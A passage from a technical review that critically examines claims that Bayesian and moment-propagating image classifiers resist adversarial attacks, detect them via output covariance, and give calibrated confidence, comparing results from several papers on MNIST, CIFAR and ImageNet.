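On MNIST, Dera and colleagues used only FGSM and targeted the digit 3. The table shows accuracy at three bounds, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Bound | Sigma points | First-order | Bayes by Backprop | Ordinary CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% | 91.5% | 58.7% |
| 0.2 | 84.9% | 84.4% | 45.9% | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | 66.1% | 51.6% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

The attack pushes images towards the class 3, so it can't cause a genuine 3 to be misclassified. Genuine 3s make up 10.1% of the test set, so a fully successful attack would lower accuracy to 10.1%, and the ordinary CNN's accuracy is close to that.

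The advantage also appears on other kinds of image. On the brain scans, FGSM lowers the ordinary CNN's Dice score for the complete tumour from 0.781 to 0.434, but it lowers the first-order version's score only from 0.808 to 0.774. The gap is smaller on a second radar image, of Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany, where the two propagating networks reach 67.7% and 68.7% under the strongest attack and the ordinary CNN reaches 59.3%.

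The CIFAR-10 test is more demanding because it includes PGD and deeper networks, one with ten convolutional layers and the other an 18-layer ResNet. The highest of the three attack levels has a bound of 0.033, or 8.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column gives accuracy under a transfer attack, in which Dera and colleagues made the adversarial images against a network of the same architecture trained without propagation.

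| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma points, ten layers | 91.7% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 88.6% |
| First-order, ten layers | 91.8% | 70.6% | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| Propagating ResNet | 90.0% | 79.1% | 69.8% | 79.3% |
| Dropout, ten layers | 91.7% | 56.9% | 42.9% | not tested |
| Plain ResNet | 91.1% | 47.5% | 13.8% | not tested |

### Signs that the attack was weak

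These attacks were also targeted, which makes them a weaker test of accuracy. For example, a change of 0.02 per pixel might be enough to make a network classify a picture of a truck as "automobile", while "cat" takes 0.05. With a bound of 0.033, an untargeted attack would succeed, but an attack aimed only at "cat" may fail. The usual remedy is to attack without a target or to try every wrong class in turn.

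The paper gives a PGD step size of 1 and a maximum of 40 steps, but does not make clear what scale the step size uses. If it uses the same scale as the bound of 0.033, a single step is 30 times the maximum change allowed, and the projection moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its permitted range. If the loss peaked at a change of 0.02 in some pixel, the attack would overshoot to 0.033, where the gradient reverses, then jump to −0.033 and never reach the peak. If the step size means 1/255, it is a sensible choice. Either way, repeated steps strengthened the attack on the plain ResNet, whose accuracy fell from 47.5% under FGSM to 13.8% under PGD.

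Using 40 attack steps instead of one lowers the accuracy of the two ten-layer propagating networks by less than one additional percentage point. One possible reason is that the loss of these networks is almost linear around each image, so the first gradient already gives a good direction for the attack. Another is that the later gradients give bad directions. The accuracies alone aren't enough to tell which explanation applies.

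Comparison with other tests suggests that Dera and colleagues' attack was too weak against at least one of the competing networks. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) ran an untargeted PGD attack, with 40 steps and a bound of 8/255, on an 18-layer ResNet with dropout in *Attacking Bayes*, also using CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell to 4.2%, whereas Dera and colleagues report 42.9% for their dropout network at a slightly larger bound. The architectures differ, and even a fully successful targeted attack leaves about 10% of images correctly classified, but these differences don't seem large enough to explain a gap of almost 39 points. If the attack missed so many weaknesses in the dropout network, it may have missed them in the propagating network too.

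### Why the transfer check does not rule out gradient masking

To check for gradient masking, Dera and colleagues compare white-box attacks with transfer attacks. They reason that a transfer attack does not need the defended model's gradients, so if it does more damage than the white-box attack, those gradients must be defective. In 17 of their 18 comparisons, the transfer attack does less damage. The exception is the propagating ResNet under the strongest FGSM attack, at 79.0% against 79.1%, a difference of ten test images, which is well within chance. They conclude that their networks do not mask their gradients.

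A white-box attack should fool a network at least as often as images transferred from another network do, because an attacker with full knowledge of the model could use those images too. Passing this check doesn't prove that a network is robust, because both attacks can be weak. Suppose a network's true accuracy under the best possible attack is 10%. Partly masked gradients might let the white-box attack fool it on only 30% of images, leaving 70% accuracy, while images made against a different network might fool it on only 12%, leaving 88%. The network would pass the check even though the white-box result overstates its true accuracy under attack by 60 percentage points.

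The transferred images in this test only slightly reduced the ten-layer networks' accuracy. The strongest PGD images lowered the sigma-point version's accuracy from 91.7% to 88.6%. The substitute had the same architecture, but ordinary training gave it different weights and probably different weaknesses. A substitute trained to copy the defended network's outputs would have been a stronger test.

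Transfer results can easily be mistaken for robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary and Bayesian networks on photographs of German traffic signs. Under PGD with a bound of 0.10, the ordinary CNN kept 2.4% accuracy and a network trained with Bayes by Backprop kept 78.8%. But the researchers made all the attack images against the ordinary CNN, so PGD, which the paper lists as a white-box attack, was a transfer attack on the Bayesian networks. The comparison also lacks a second ordinary CNN, which would show how much protection different weights alone give.

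Gradient-free attacks provide a better check. Preble and colleagues injected noise into a network's hidden layers. Stronger noise gave better protection against strong gradient attacks, but weaker noise sometimes did better against the gradient-free Square attack. This may mean that some of the apparent protection comes from making gradients less useful to the attacker. Dera and colleagues report no gradient-free attack.

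### Attacking through the mean network

An attacker can test the first-order version directly by copying its mean weights into an ordinary CNN and attacking the copy, because the mean network alone decides the class. The copy runs much faster, so the attacker can try many more steps, restarts and targets. The same shortcut works on the method of Petersen and colleagues, since its output mean is the ordinary network's output.

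Such an attack also avoids a possible fault in the loss. Dera and colleagues do not state which loss their attacks used. If it was the Gaussian score from training, a targeted attack could improve the score without moving the prediction towards the target. For example, if the mean output for the target class is near 0 and the attacker wants 1, the score is about −47.7 at a variance of 0.01 and −0.5 at a variance of 1. The attack might therefore increase the variance instead of changing the class. This would produce high accuracy and a steep rise in variance, both of which Dera and colleagues report, but they give too little detail to show whether it happened.

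They report no attack through the mean network. Feng and colleagues recommend a closely related test for any Bayesian network that seems to withstand attack. The tester first raises the limit on how much the attacker can change the image, because every classifier should fail when that limit is large enough. If the network still withstands the attack, the tester attacks a deterministic network built from the parameters of the posterior.

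In the sigma-point version, the mean network only approximates the full model's means, because the variance affects them. Adversarial images made against the mean network are still a natural starting point for a white-box attack on the full model, and they would probably transfer better than images made against a separately trained network of the same architecture.

If all layers of the propagating ResNet use the first-order rule, its mean network is a plain 18-layer ResNet. The reported result then implies that this plain network should keep about 70% accuracy under the same attack, even though it was trained without attacked images. Anyone with the trained weights could check this using standard software.

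### The theoretical case for Bayesian robustness

Carbone and colleagues proposed in 2020 that Bayesian networks in general resist gradient attacks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proved a version of this claim.

Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, which the argument models as a surface with fewer dimensions than there are pixels. If a network fits every point on this surface perfectly, its loss is zero everywhere on it, so a gradient attack can raise the loss only by leaving the surface. The training data do not determine the network's slope in those outward directions. For any very wide network with outward slope $v$, another fits the data equally well and has slope $-v$. Averaging over the posterior can cancel these slopes, even if an attacker could fool each sampled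 network separately.

For example, a pixel may be black in every training image. One sampled network may give it a weight of 0.3 and another −0.3. If an attacker brightens the pixel, the two networks' outputs change in opposite directions and their average stays the same.

The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new image $x$ and the training images $x_n$:

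$$\bar f(x) = \sum_n c_n K(x, x_n)$$

The constants $c_n$ depend only on the training data. In the simplest case, the similarity is a function $g$ of the dot product $x \cdot x_n$. The slope of the prediction in a direction $v$ is then

$$\sum_n c_n\, g'(x \cdot x_n)\,(v \cdot x_n)$$

If all the images lie in a flat subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it, every $v \cdot x_n$ is zero, and so is the slope.

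The similarity functions of actual network architectures also depend on $x \cdot x$, whose slope along $v$ is $2\,v \cdot x$. This slope is zero when $x$ lies in the subspace but generally nonzero when it doesn't. The theorem therefore shows that the outward gradient is zero at the original image, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same nearby. A PGD attack that starts with a small random change to the image could find a usable gradient.

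Bortolussi and colleagues note that the result also requires infinite width and the true posterior. The outward slopes cancel for any amount of data, but the slopes along the surface disappear only if the loss is zero everywhere on it, which in their argument requires unlimited data. In finite networks, the average gradient is small but not zero, and FGSM uses only its sign, so even a tiny gradient can guide an attack.

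A small regression experiment supports the theory. The data lay along a line in a plane, and for networks with 512 hidden units, the average slope away from that line was between 0.01 and 0.05 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.12 with ordinary training. On MNIST, with perturbations bounded by 0.1, PGD failed on 86% of images for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 51% with Bayes by Backprop and 33% with ordinary training. The MNIST results depend on the quality of the attack.

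### What happened when the attacks were corrected

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness and found errors in the attacks, though they do not dispute the theorem. The code of Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues had three faults that together made the networks look robust.

Some logits were so large that the gradient became exactly zero for many images, as in the example with a gap of 200. The code also applied the softmax twice, because the network already output probabilities and the standard loss function applies its own softmax. With ten classes, the loss then ranges only from 1.46 to 2.46 and is almost flat wherever the network is confident.

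The third fault was that the code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses. A Bayesian network predicts with the average probability over many sets of weights, so an attacker should follow the gradient of the loss of that average. If one sampled network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, the attacker needs to fool the first to change the average prediction, because the second is already wrong. The correct gradient weights the first network's logit slope about nine times as heavily as the second's, whereas the average of separate gradients weights the second's about ten times as heavily as the first's.

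After correcting these faults, Feng and colleagues obtained the following accuracies on MNIST:

| Network | Attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Bayes by Backprop | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Bayes by Backprop | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The MNIST results in the 2022 paper by Bortolussi and colleagues still rely on averaged gradients. They also include ZOO, a gradient-free attack that was less effective against the Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes in the output, so it can also fail when very large logits make the loss flat.

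Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. The table gives the accuracy of 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.18% |
| Dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.23% |
| Plain | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.74% |

Bayes by Backprop and the plain network differ by half a point, much less than the 2.3-point variation reported for Bayes by Backprop. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 0.57% accuracy, against 1.10% for a plain one, so a more accurate posterior did not help either.

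The MNIST results of Dera and colleagues may not hold under stronger attacks, because they were measured only under FGSM. Function-space variational inference, which fits the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights, is 20 points ahead of the plain network in the FGSM column but has no meaningful lead under PGD, a stronger attack.

The Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues tested all average predictions over sampled weights or dropout patterns. None propagates moments, so the tests do not directly refute Dera and colleagues. But the tests do undermine the general argument that a network resists attacks because it represents uncertainty about its weights.

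Random predictions cause a further problem for attackers. Liu and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on attacked images, a method they called Adv-BNN, and reported that these were more robust than ordinary networks trained the same way. Their attack drew one new set of weights at each PGD step. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) noted that the gradient from a single draw can point in an unrepresentative direction. He repeated the test on STL-10, another set of colour photographs, with gradients averaged over several draws.

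| Network | One draw, bound 0.035 | Averaged, bound 0.035 | One draw, bound 0.07 | Averaged, bound 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained with averaged gradients | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

An ordinary network trained on attacked images, with settings that Zimmermann tuned, reached 30.6% and 10.8% at the two bounds, so the original Adv-BNN no longer had an advantage. The version trained with averaged gradients kept a small lead, which Zimmermann thought might come from the choice of settings.

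First-order and sigma-point propagation avoid this problem because their predictions involve no random draws. The problem affects the version by Carannante and colleagues, which samples at each activation function, so an attack on that version should average over the samples.

### Recognising an attack from the covariance

An attack that fools a network might still be detectable. Dera and colleagues claim that the output covariance reveals a targeted attack and distinguishes it from random noise. They averaged the absolute covariances between the ten classes over all 10,000 MNIST test images. Without noise, the covariances between different classes were close to zero. Gaussian noise raised them without a clear pattern. When the attack tried to make the network classify images as 3, the covariances between 3 and all the other classes rose.

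The comparison is fair in one respect, because the noise and the attack reduced accuracy to similar levels, 86.7% and 84.9% for the sigma-point version. But an average over 10,000 images with the same target does not show whether the pattern is visible in a single image. Dera and colleagues do not report how many attacks a detector would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Because every attacked image in this test was pushed towards 3, an unusually high number of 3s in an ordinary classifier's predictions might also reveal the attack.

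The softmax rule can produce the pattern even if the logits' variances never change. For three classes with independent logits of variance 1, the table gives the first-order covariance between the correct class and the target as the attack proceeds.

| Stage | Correct class | Target | Third class | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0003 |
| Partly successful attack | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
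| Fully successful attack | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −0.0003 |

The covariance grows by a factor of about 400 near the decision boundary and shrinks again once the network confidently predicts the wrong class. An attacker who continues past the boundary can therefore remove this signal, unless the variances of the logits rise enough to compensate.

Dera and colleagues also found that the output variance rises faster under attack than under Gaussian noise of the same strength. This is unsurprising, because an attack does far more damage than random noise of equal size. Their attacker also did not try to keep the variance low. In a first-order network, the variance is a fixed function of the pixels, so an attacker can compute its gradient and use that to lower the variance directly.

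Feng and colleagues tested this kind of attack on networks that sample their weights. Their attack, PGD+, takes 40 steps to change the predicted class and then 40 more to reduce the uncertainty, without exceeding the original bound. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain ones first. Their score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier is right on all clean images and wrong on all attacked ones, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one about 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%.

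| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, MNIST | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MNIST | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |

Uncertainty is a good detector of FGSM attacks. Under PGD, the Bayes by Backprop networks are more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, even though PGD only tries to change the class. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST is an exception, with detection still somewhat better than random.

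An attacker can also use the uncertainty to disguise images that the classifier should reject. Feng and colleagues gave MNIST classifiers digits mixed with pictures of clothing, and altered the clothing pictures to lower the uncertainty. For Bayes by Backprop, the same score fell from 83.9% to 18.0%, so the classifier rejected most of the digits before the clothing.

An earlier study by Smith and Gal reported that a dropout network's uncertainty could help detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found errors in that study's code: a double softmax, faulty cropping of the noisy comparison images and leaking batch statistics. After they corrected these, detection was no better than chance.

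### How adversarial training compares

Adversarial training creates new attacked images throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It remains the standard defence, although it needs about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Feng and colleagues describe it as the only approach whose measured robustness at the usual bounds has survived years of attempts to break it.

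Researchers usually compare such defences using AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that includes the gradient-free Square attack. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) gives 73.71% as the best earlier accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for a model without post-processing. That model was trained on 500 million artificial images and reached 93.68% on clean photographs. Stalder and colleagues raised the accuracy under AutoAttack to 74.32% by adding noise and a smoothing filter to the input, using a smaller network and 50 million artificial images, but their clean accuracy was lower, at 90.12%. Their accuracy was 73.00%, slightly below the earlier best, under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the added noise.

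Randomness can make a defence without adversarial training look stronger than it is. A smaller network with noise added to its input kept 25.5% accuracy under an ordinary iterated attack but only 12.0% when the attack averaged over the noise.

The 70% that Dera and colleagues report is close to the accuracy of the best adversarially trained models, but it comes from a much weaker test. Stalder and colleagues adversarially trained a 28-layer network with a million artificial images, and it reached 61.6% under AutoAttack. Dera and colleagues' ten-layer network, trained without attacked images, would have to outperform it by about eight points to reach 70% on the same test.

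## Does their confidence match their accuracy on ordinary test images?

Dera and colleagues begin their 2021 paper by saying that ordinary networks cannot provide calibrated confidence, but neither that paper nor the 2019 one reports an expected calibration error (ECE). Other groups have since measured ECE for related methods. For a convolutional network on ImageNet, moment propagation improves calibration about as much as temperature scaling, which takes almost no extra computation. For some transformers, moment propagation improves calibration more than temperature scaling does.

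### From a variance to a probability

On MNIST digits with little noise, Dera and colleagues report an average output variance of about 2.4 for the first-order version and 1.8 for the sigma-point version. The two versions are almost equally accurate, so a variance one third larger does not mean more errors. Neither number can be a variance of class probabilities, because the variances of ten probabilities that sum to 1 add up to at most 0.9. Either the first-order rule, which ignores the bounds on softmax outputs, overestimates the variance, or the plotted values include a scaling factor. A user also cannot infer the network's error rate from a variance of 2.4.

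The variance can still be useful. In the brain scans it is highest along the edges of the tumours, and Dera and colleagues suggest that physicians could review those regions first. This only requires the variance to be higher where predictions are more likely to be wrong. To get a calibrated confidence, one would group held-out images by variance, measure each group's accuracy, and report that accuracy for new images with similar variance. The paper does not do this.

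Even a correct variance does not measure how often the network is wrong. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for 100 images, and all plausible settings of the weights agree on 0.7. The variance is then close to zero, but a calibrated network will be wrong on about 30 of the images. The probability comes from the mean output, which in the first-order version does not depend on the variances. That version therefore has the same ECE as an ordinary CNN with the same mean weights, and anyone with the trained weights could compute it in one run over the test set.

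An early study shows how easily uncertainty estimates that rank predictions well can be mistaken for calibrated ones. In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained networks with dropout and then propagated the variance that dropout causes, instead of running the network many times. They tested this on Bayesian SegNet, a convolutional network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, and compared the propagated variance with the variance across 50 dropout samples. The propagated variance was far too small. It differed from the sampled variance by a mean absolute amount equal to 93.7% of the average sampled variance, so it was typically about one sixteenth as large.

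Postels and colleagues then sorted the pixels by uncertainty and plotted the error rate against the rank. The curves for propagation and sampling looked alike, which they took as a sign of similar calibration. But dividing every variance by 16 would leave the ranks unchanged, so the plot tests only whether the uncertainties are in the right order. The propagated standard deviations were about a quarter as large as the sampled ones, so a warning threshold chosen from the sampled values would have produced hardly any warnings when applied to the propagated ones.

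Log-likelihood is a stricter test because it depends on the size of the variance. Postels and colleagues measured it on nine regression data sets, using small networks and full covariance matrices. Propagation came close to dropout sampling on most of them. Higher scores are better, and propagation scored −2.65 on Boston house prices, against −2.55 for dropout sampling, and −2.10 on yacht resistance, against −2.32. They tuned the assumed noise in the data separately for each method, which can partly make up for a propagated variance of the wrong size.

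### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits of a trained network by one constant, the temperature $T$, chosen to minimize the negative log-likelihood on held-out images. Suppose a two-class classifier's logits differ by 4 on every image, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but the classifier is right only 88% of the time. The best temperature is then about 2, which halves the difference and lowers the confidence to 0.88.

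A propagated variance has much the same effect. For two classes, a common approximation to the average probability divides the mean gap $\mu$ by a number that depends on the gap's variance $v$:

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu/T}}, \qquad T = \sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}$$

If the variance $v$ is the same for every image, this is exactly temperature scaling. A variance of 4, for example, gives every image a temperature of 1.6. Propagation can do better only if the variance differs between images in a way that matches their errors. For two images that both have a gap of 4, variances of 1 and 16 give confidences of 0.97 and 0.81, whereas a shared temperature of 1.6 would give both 0.92.

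Wieczorek and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same trained weights. They used the same held-out data to fit the temperature, Streamlining's single variance factor and the several factors of Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP). The table gives their results for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better for both AURC and ECE.

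| Prediction method | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet AURC | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 AURC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 3.48% | 6.26 | 77.2% | 4.64% | 2.42 | 87.2% |
| Mean network with temperature scaling | 1.34% | 6.28 | 77.2% | 2.80% | 2.46 | 87.2% |
| 2 weight samples | 1.18% | 6.69 | 76.4% | 2.69% | 2.47 | 87.0% |
| 4 weight samples | 1.60% | 6.49 | 76.9% | 1.99% | 2.32 | 87.5% |
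| Streamlining | 1.43% | 6.28 | 77.2% | 3.01% | 2.48 | 87.2% |
| CVP | 1.40% | 6.18 | 77.5% | 1.91% | 2.16 | 88.1% |

On ImageNet, temperature scaling, Streamlining and CVP all cut the ECE by about 60%, and the differences between them are too small to matter. Temperature scaling runs as fast as an ordinary network, while CVP takes almost three times as long. The result does not depend on the choice of bins. With adaptive bins, the calibration error is 1.31% for temperature scaling and 1.40% for CVP.

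Using two weight samples gives the lowest ECE on ImageNet, but also the lowest accuracy and the worst AURC. Someone who chose a method by ECE alone would therefore pick the one whose confidence is least useful for deciding which images to hand over to a person.

The transformer results favour propagation more clearly. On CIFAR-100, CVP gives an ECE about a third lower than temperature scaling does. Streamlining, which also propagates variances but leaves the hidden-layer means unchanged, does slightly worse than temperature scaling. The gap is narrower for a much smaller transformer on CIFAR-10, where ECE is 1.11% with temperature scaling and 0.91% with CVP.

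### Ranking and accuracy

CVP has the best AURC on both data sets, but the AURC also falls when a network simply makes fewer errors. It helps to work out how low it could be. If a network with error rate $r$ ranked every wrong prediction below every correct one, its AURC would be

$$r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

For the ResNet, this is 2.82 at the mean network's accuracy and 2.75 at CVP's. Subtracting these values leaves 3.46 for temperature scaling and 3.43 for CVP. So most of CVP's gain of 0.10 on ImageNet comes from extra correct predictions, and it ranks the remaining errors only slightly better. Coverage at a 1% error rate barely changes, from 23.5% of images to 23.8%, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3 points.

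For the CIFAR-100 transformer, the same subtraction leaves 1.60 for temperature scaling and 1.42 for CVP, so CVP improves the ranking itself by about a tenth. At an error rate of 1%, CVP can answer 56.9% of the images and the temperature-scaled network 51.9%. Four weight samples reach 56.0% but take about one and a half times as long as CVP. CVP can improve the ranking because its exact-moment rules change the means inside the network by a different amount for each image, which a single shared temperature cannot do.

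Negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, depends on both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities, and it shows the same contrast. Compared with temperature scaling, CVP lowers it from 0.88 to 0.86 on ImageNet and from 0.47 to 0.42 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, this raises the geometric mean probability of the correct class from about 0.63 to 0.66.

The training settings may favour CVP on the transformers, because Wieczorek and colleagues chose those that gave the best AURC on validation images when averaging eight weight samples. These settings may not suit the mean network, so a network tuned for single predictions might have been a stronger competitor. Wieczorek and colleagues took the ImageNet networks from earlier work by Shen and colleagues.

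### What the weights contribute and what propagation contributes

A propagated prediction can be well calibrated because the learned distribution over the weights is good, because the propagation rules carry it to the output accurately, or because the factors fitted on held-out images correct whatever is wrong. The results of Wieczorek and colleagues partly separate these explanations, since every method in the next table uses the same weights. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, three of which combine images with text.

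| Prediction method | Numbers fitted on held-out data | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean network | None | 5.42% |
| Mean network with temperature scaling | One | 2.98% |
| 4 weight samples | None | 2.16% |
| Streamlining | None | 5.24% |
| Streamlining | One | 2.83% |
| CVP | None | 4.06% |
| CVP | One | 2.24% |
| CVP | Several | 2.19% |

Four samples from the weight distribution lower the average ECE from 5.42% to 2.16% without any fitting. With no fitted factors, CVP's exact-moment rules achieve about two fifths of that reduction, and Streamlining's linearised rules about a twentieth. The fitted factors account for the rest. For calibration, one factor at the output is nearly as good as several, although separate factors did improve the ranking of errors.

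Small differences in this table mean little because the first three rows come from a separate set of averages in the same paper, which gives 2.06% for the full version of CVP and 3.06% for Streamlining. The effect of temperature scaling also varies by benchmark, which its average doesn't show. It hardly changes the ECE on two benchmarks with questions about images (3.83% to 3.74% and 7.72% to 7.68%). CVP reaches 3.17% and 3.69% on these, and four samples reach 2.15% and 2.06%. Temperature scaling works well on the other four benchmarks, where CVP has a clear lead only on CIFAR-100.

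All of these weights come from the IVON optimiser, and the comparison includes no conventionally trained network. Shen and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 that IVON's mean weights can have a higher ECE than weights from ordinary gradient descent. A conventional ResNet with temperature scaling might therefore match CVP in a third of the running time, but nobody has reported that test.

Li and colleagues report larger gains over sampling with their method, Streamlining. They fine-tuned vision transformers and treated only the attention layers in the last two blocks as uncertain. On CIFAR-100 with IVON weights, the ECE was 4.7% with 50 samples and 2.3% with Streamlining. With a Laplace approximation instead of IVON, it was 11.4% with sampling and 1.7% with Streamlining.

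However, Li and colleagues fitted a variance factor for their own method but not for sampling. This factor seems to explain most of the gain, since Streamlining without it is barely better than the mean network in the table above. A fair test would also fit a temperature to the averaged samples. Even with the factor, Streamlining was worse calibrated than sampling on one set of medical images, where its ECE was 7.5%, against 5.2% for 1,000 samples from the same IVON distribution.

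Another of their experiments shows that propagation can also harm calibration. They applied the moment matching of Wu and colleagues to small, fully connected networks, keeping only the variances, and compared it with their linearised rule. On MNIST, moment matching gave 94.9% accuracy and an ECE of 49.8%, while the linearised rule gave 97.6% accuracy and an ECE of 2.7%. At 94.9% accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 5.1 points of the ECE, so the network must have been severely underconfident, with an average confidence of at most about 55%. The lower accuracy also indicates that the variances had shifted the means, and a single factor at the output cannot undo that shift. CVP also uses exact moments for its activation functions, but it corrects the variances before they reach those layers.

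### Bayesian layers on top of a fixed network

Thompson and colleagues compared methods that make only the last layers of a network uncertain. They froze a trained Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with unusually many kernels per layer, and trained various small networks on the 640 features it computes for each image. Their own small network has one Bayesian layer of 64 ReLU units followed by a readout with fixed weights. They use characteristic functions to compute the exact distribution of its outputs.

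| Network on top of the frozen features | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-10 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic functions (Thompson and colleagues) | 3.14% | 0.790 | 2.45% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 4.84% | 0.809 | 1.90% |
| No weight distribution | 5.56% | 0.782 | 2.50% |
| Moment propagation (Wu and colleagues) | 7.94% | 0.847 | 1.45% |
| Moment propagation (Wright and colleagues) | 7.97% | 0.847 | 1.44% |
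| Last-layer Laplace | 29.29% | 1.109 | 1.32% |

On CIFAR-100, the ECE of the characteristic-function network is 35% below that of Bayes by Backprop, the next best. The two moment-propagating networks do worse than a plain network with no weight distribution. On CIFAR-10, the order largely reverses. The last-layer Laplace approximation moves from last place to first, both moment-propagating networks do well, and the characteristic-function network has no real advantage over the plain one. Thompson and colleagues conclude that their method helps most when there are many classes, but two data sets are too few to show that the number of classes is the reason.

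Besides propagating uncertainty differently, these networks have different training objectives, and the characteristic-function network allows correlations between the weights that enter a unit. Its advantage could therefore come from either the weights it learned or the exact output distribution. The two forms of moment propagation are easier to compare because they differ mainly in how accurately they compute covariances. Their results are nearly identical, which suggests that more accurate covariances do not improve calibration in such a shallow network.

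All the convolutional layers have fixed weights in this experiment, so it does not test propagation through a CNN. The main comparison also omits temperature scaling, which cut the ResNet's ECE on ImageNet by more than half. A similar reduction on CIFAR-100 would bring the plain network's ECE below 3%, lower than that of any method in the table. The plain network also has the lowest negative log-likelihood on that dataset.

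## How do accuracy and confidence hold up when images differ from the training data?

When images differ from the training data, most classifiers lose accuracy faster than they lose confidence. A propagated variance could correct this if it rose on unfamiliar images. Dera and colleagues show that the variance of their networks rises as images get noisier, but noise also increases the squared pixel values, which alone raises the variance. In broader tests of other Bayesian networks, most of which sample their weights, some are no better calibrated on altered images than an ordinary network, and ensembles of ordinary networks usually do better.

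### How the variance changes with noise

Dera and colleagues plot the average output variance against the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the image with that of the noise in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. At 20 dB the image has 100 times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

On MNIST with Gaussian noise, the variance is flat when the signal-to-noise ratio is above about 12 dB, with a value of 2.4 for the first-order version and 1.8 for the sigma-point version. As noise increases, the variance rises more steeply below 5 dB and reaches at least 7 for both versions at 0 dB. On CIFAR-10, it starts to rise with less noise, at about 25 dB.

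A class probability cannot have a variance above 0.25, but the first-order softmax rule can exceed that limit. For two classes, the rule multiplies the variance of the gap between the logits by $p^2(1-p)^2$, which is at most 0.0625. An output variance of 2.4 therefore requires a gap variance of at least 38. If the network gives the predicted class a probability of 0.98, the gap variance would have to be about 6,200, a standard deviation of 79. The logits may be that uncertain, or the plots may include a scaling factor. In either case, only changes in the output variance can serve as a warning.

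The curves are also averages over 10,000 images, and the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates for single noisy images.

### Brightness and contrast

A simpler cause can explain part of the rise. Because the weights in a kernel share one variance $\sigma^2$ and the first layer treats the image as exact, the first-layer output for a patch $x$ has variance

$$\text{Var}[z] = \sigma^2 \lVert x \rVert^2$$

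where $\lVert x \rVert^2$, the squared length of the patch, is the sum of its squared pixel values. Independent noise $n$ with mean zero and variance $s$ in each of $d$ pixels increases the expected squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x + n \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + d\,s$$

A 5 × 5 patch with a squared length of 2.5, or 0.1 per pixel, is close to the average for MNIST. Noise of variance 0.1, the lowest level in the MNIST accuracy test, adds 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 to the expected squared length and so doubles the expected variance. The same would happen with any patch of that length, whether or not its contents resemble the training data.

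If the signal-to-noise ratio is the average squared pixel divided by the noise variance, as is usual, the average first-layer variance grows by a factor of 1.06 at 12 dB, 1.32 at 5 dB and 2 at 0 dB. This matches the shape of the MNIST curves, which are flat above 12 dB and steep below 5 dB, but not their full height, because the measured variance roughly triples for the first-order version and nearly quadruples for the sigma-point version. It also doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 curves, since the factor at 25 dB is only 1.003. Later layers must therefore add to the rise in variance.

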